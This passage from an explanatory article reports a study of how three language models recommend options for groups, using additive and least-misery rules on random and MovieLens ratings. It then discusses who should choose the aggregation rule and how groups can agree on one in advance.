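The additive rule picks C and least misery picks D. Du used 600 such cases with random ratings and 600 with real film ratings from MovieLens. Each model was given every case three times, with a different prompt each time. One prompt only asked for a recommendation. Another told the model to choose a reasonable way of combining the preferences and explain it briefly. The last told it not to settle the trade-off itself, and to consult the user if different approaches could lead to different choices.

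The models recommended one option in 93% to 98% of cases when the prompt didn't say who should decide, and in every case when the user delegated the decision. When the user kept the decision, GPT recommended an option once in 1,200 cases, and Claude and Qwen never did. Instead, they explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. The prompt had told them to do this, so the result mainly shows that they follow such an instruction reliably. When both people had the same favourite, and there was little to ask about, GPT recommended it every time, Claude in 98.5% of cases and Qwen in 82.8%.

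The table shows how often the models picked the additive rule's winner when they recommended something. Nearly all their other picks were the least misery rule's winner.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings, nothing said | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Random ratings, delegated | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, nothing said | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
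| Film ratings, delegated | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

When the decision in the example above was left to the models, GPT and Qwen chose C while Claude chose D. All three could apply both rules perfectly, so they differed in which outcome they favoured. No model had a fixed policy. GPT almost always picked the additive winner on random ratings, but only slightly more than half the time on film ratings. This may be because people rate most films fairly similarly, so the additive winner often leads by less.

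When Du repeated the same prompt word for word, the choice changed in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. Someone who dislikes the first answer can therefore run the prompt again and, if they prefer the new answer, show the group only that one.

### Who should pick the rule

If nobody mentions a rule, the model's output determines whose loss counts for more, so the result depends on which model the group uses. Delegating the choice openly is more honest, but it makes the outcome no more predictable, according to Du's results. If the same 600 pairs of people delegated the decision using film ratings, they would get the additive winner 40.5% of the time from Claude and 86.0% of the time from Qwen.

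Asking the user which approach to use avoids this but lets one member decide for the group. In the example, the question goes to "You", who rates D 4 and C 1. Once this person has been told that one approach leads to C and the other to D, choosing an approach amounts to choosing an option. The other person, who rates C 9, has no say. Leaving the decision to the group requires asking everyone in it.

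Asking everyone doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the restaurant example, every member's favourite wins under one of the four rules. If all five can see the ratings and vote on the rule, each will presumably vote for the one that leads to their own favourite. The additive rule then wins with two votes, but only because Ben and Cam both want to go to Z.

A group can make its choice of rule less self-interested by agreeing on one before it knows the options and keeping it for a series of dinners. Keeping the same rule also spares people from discussing it every week. Code can then apply the rule, and a language model can collect the preferences and explain the result. Designers who must set a default can tell users what it is and let the group change it before it knows the options.

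Even then, members may know their own tastes well enough to predict which rule will suit them. Eli, who likes few restaurants, has reason to argue for least misery before anyone has suggested one. Ben and Cam, who like the same things, have reason to argue for the sum.
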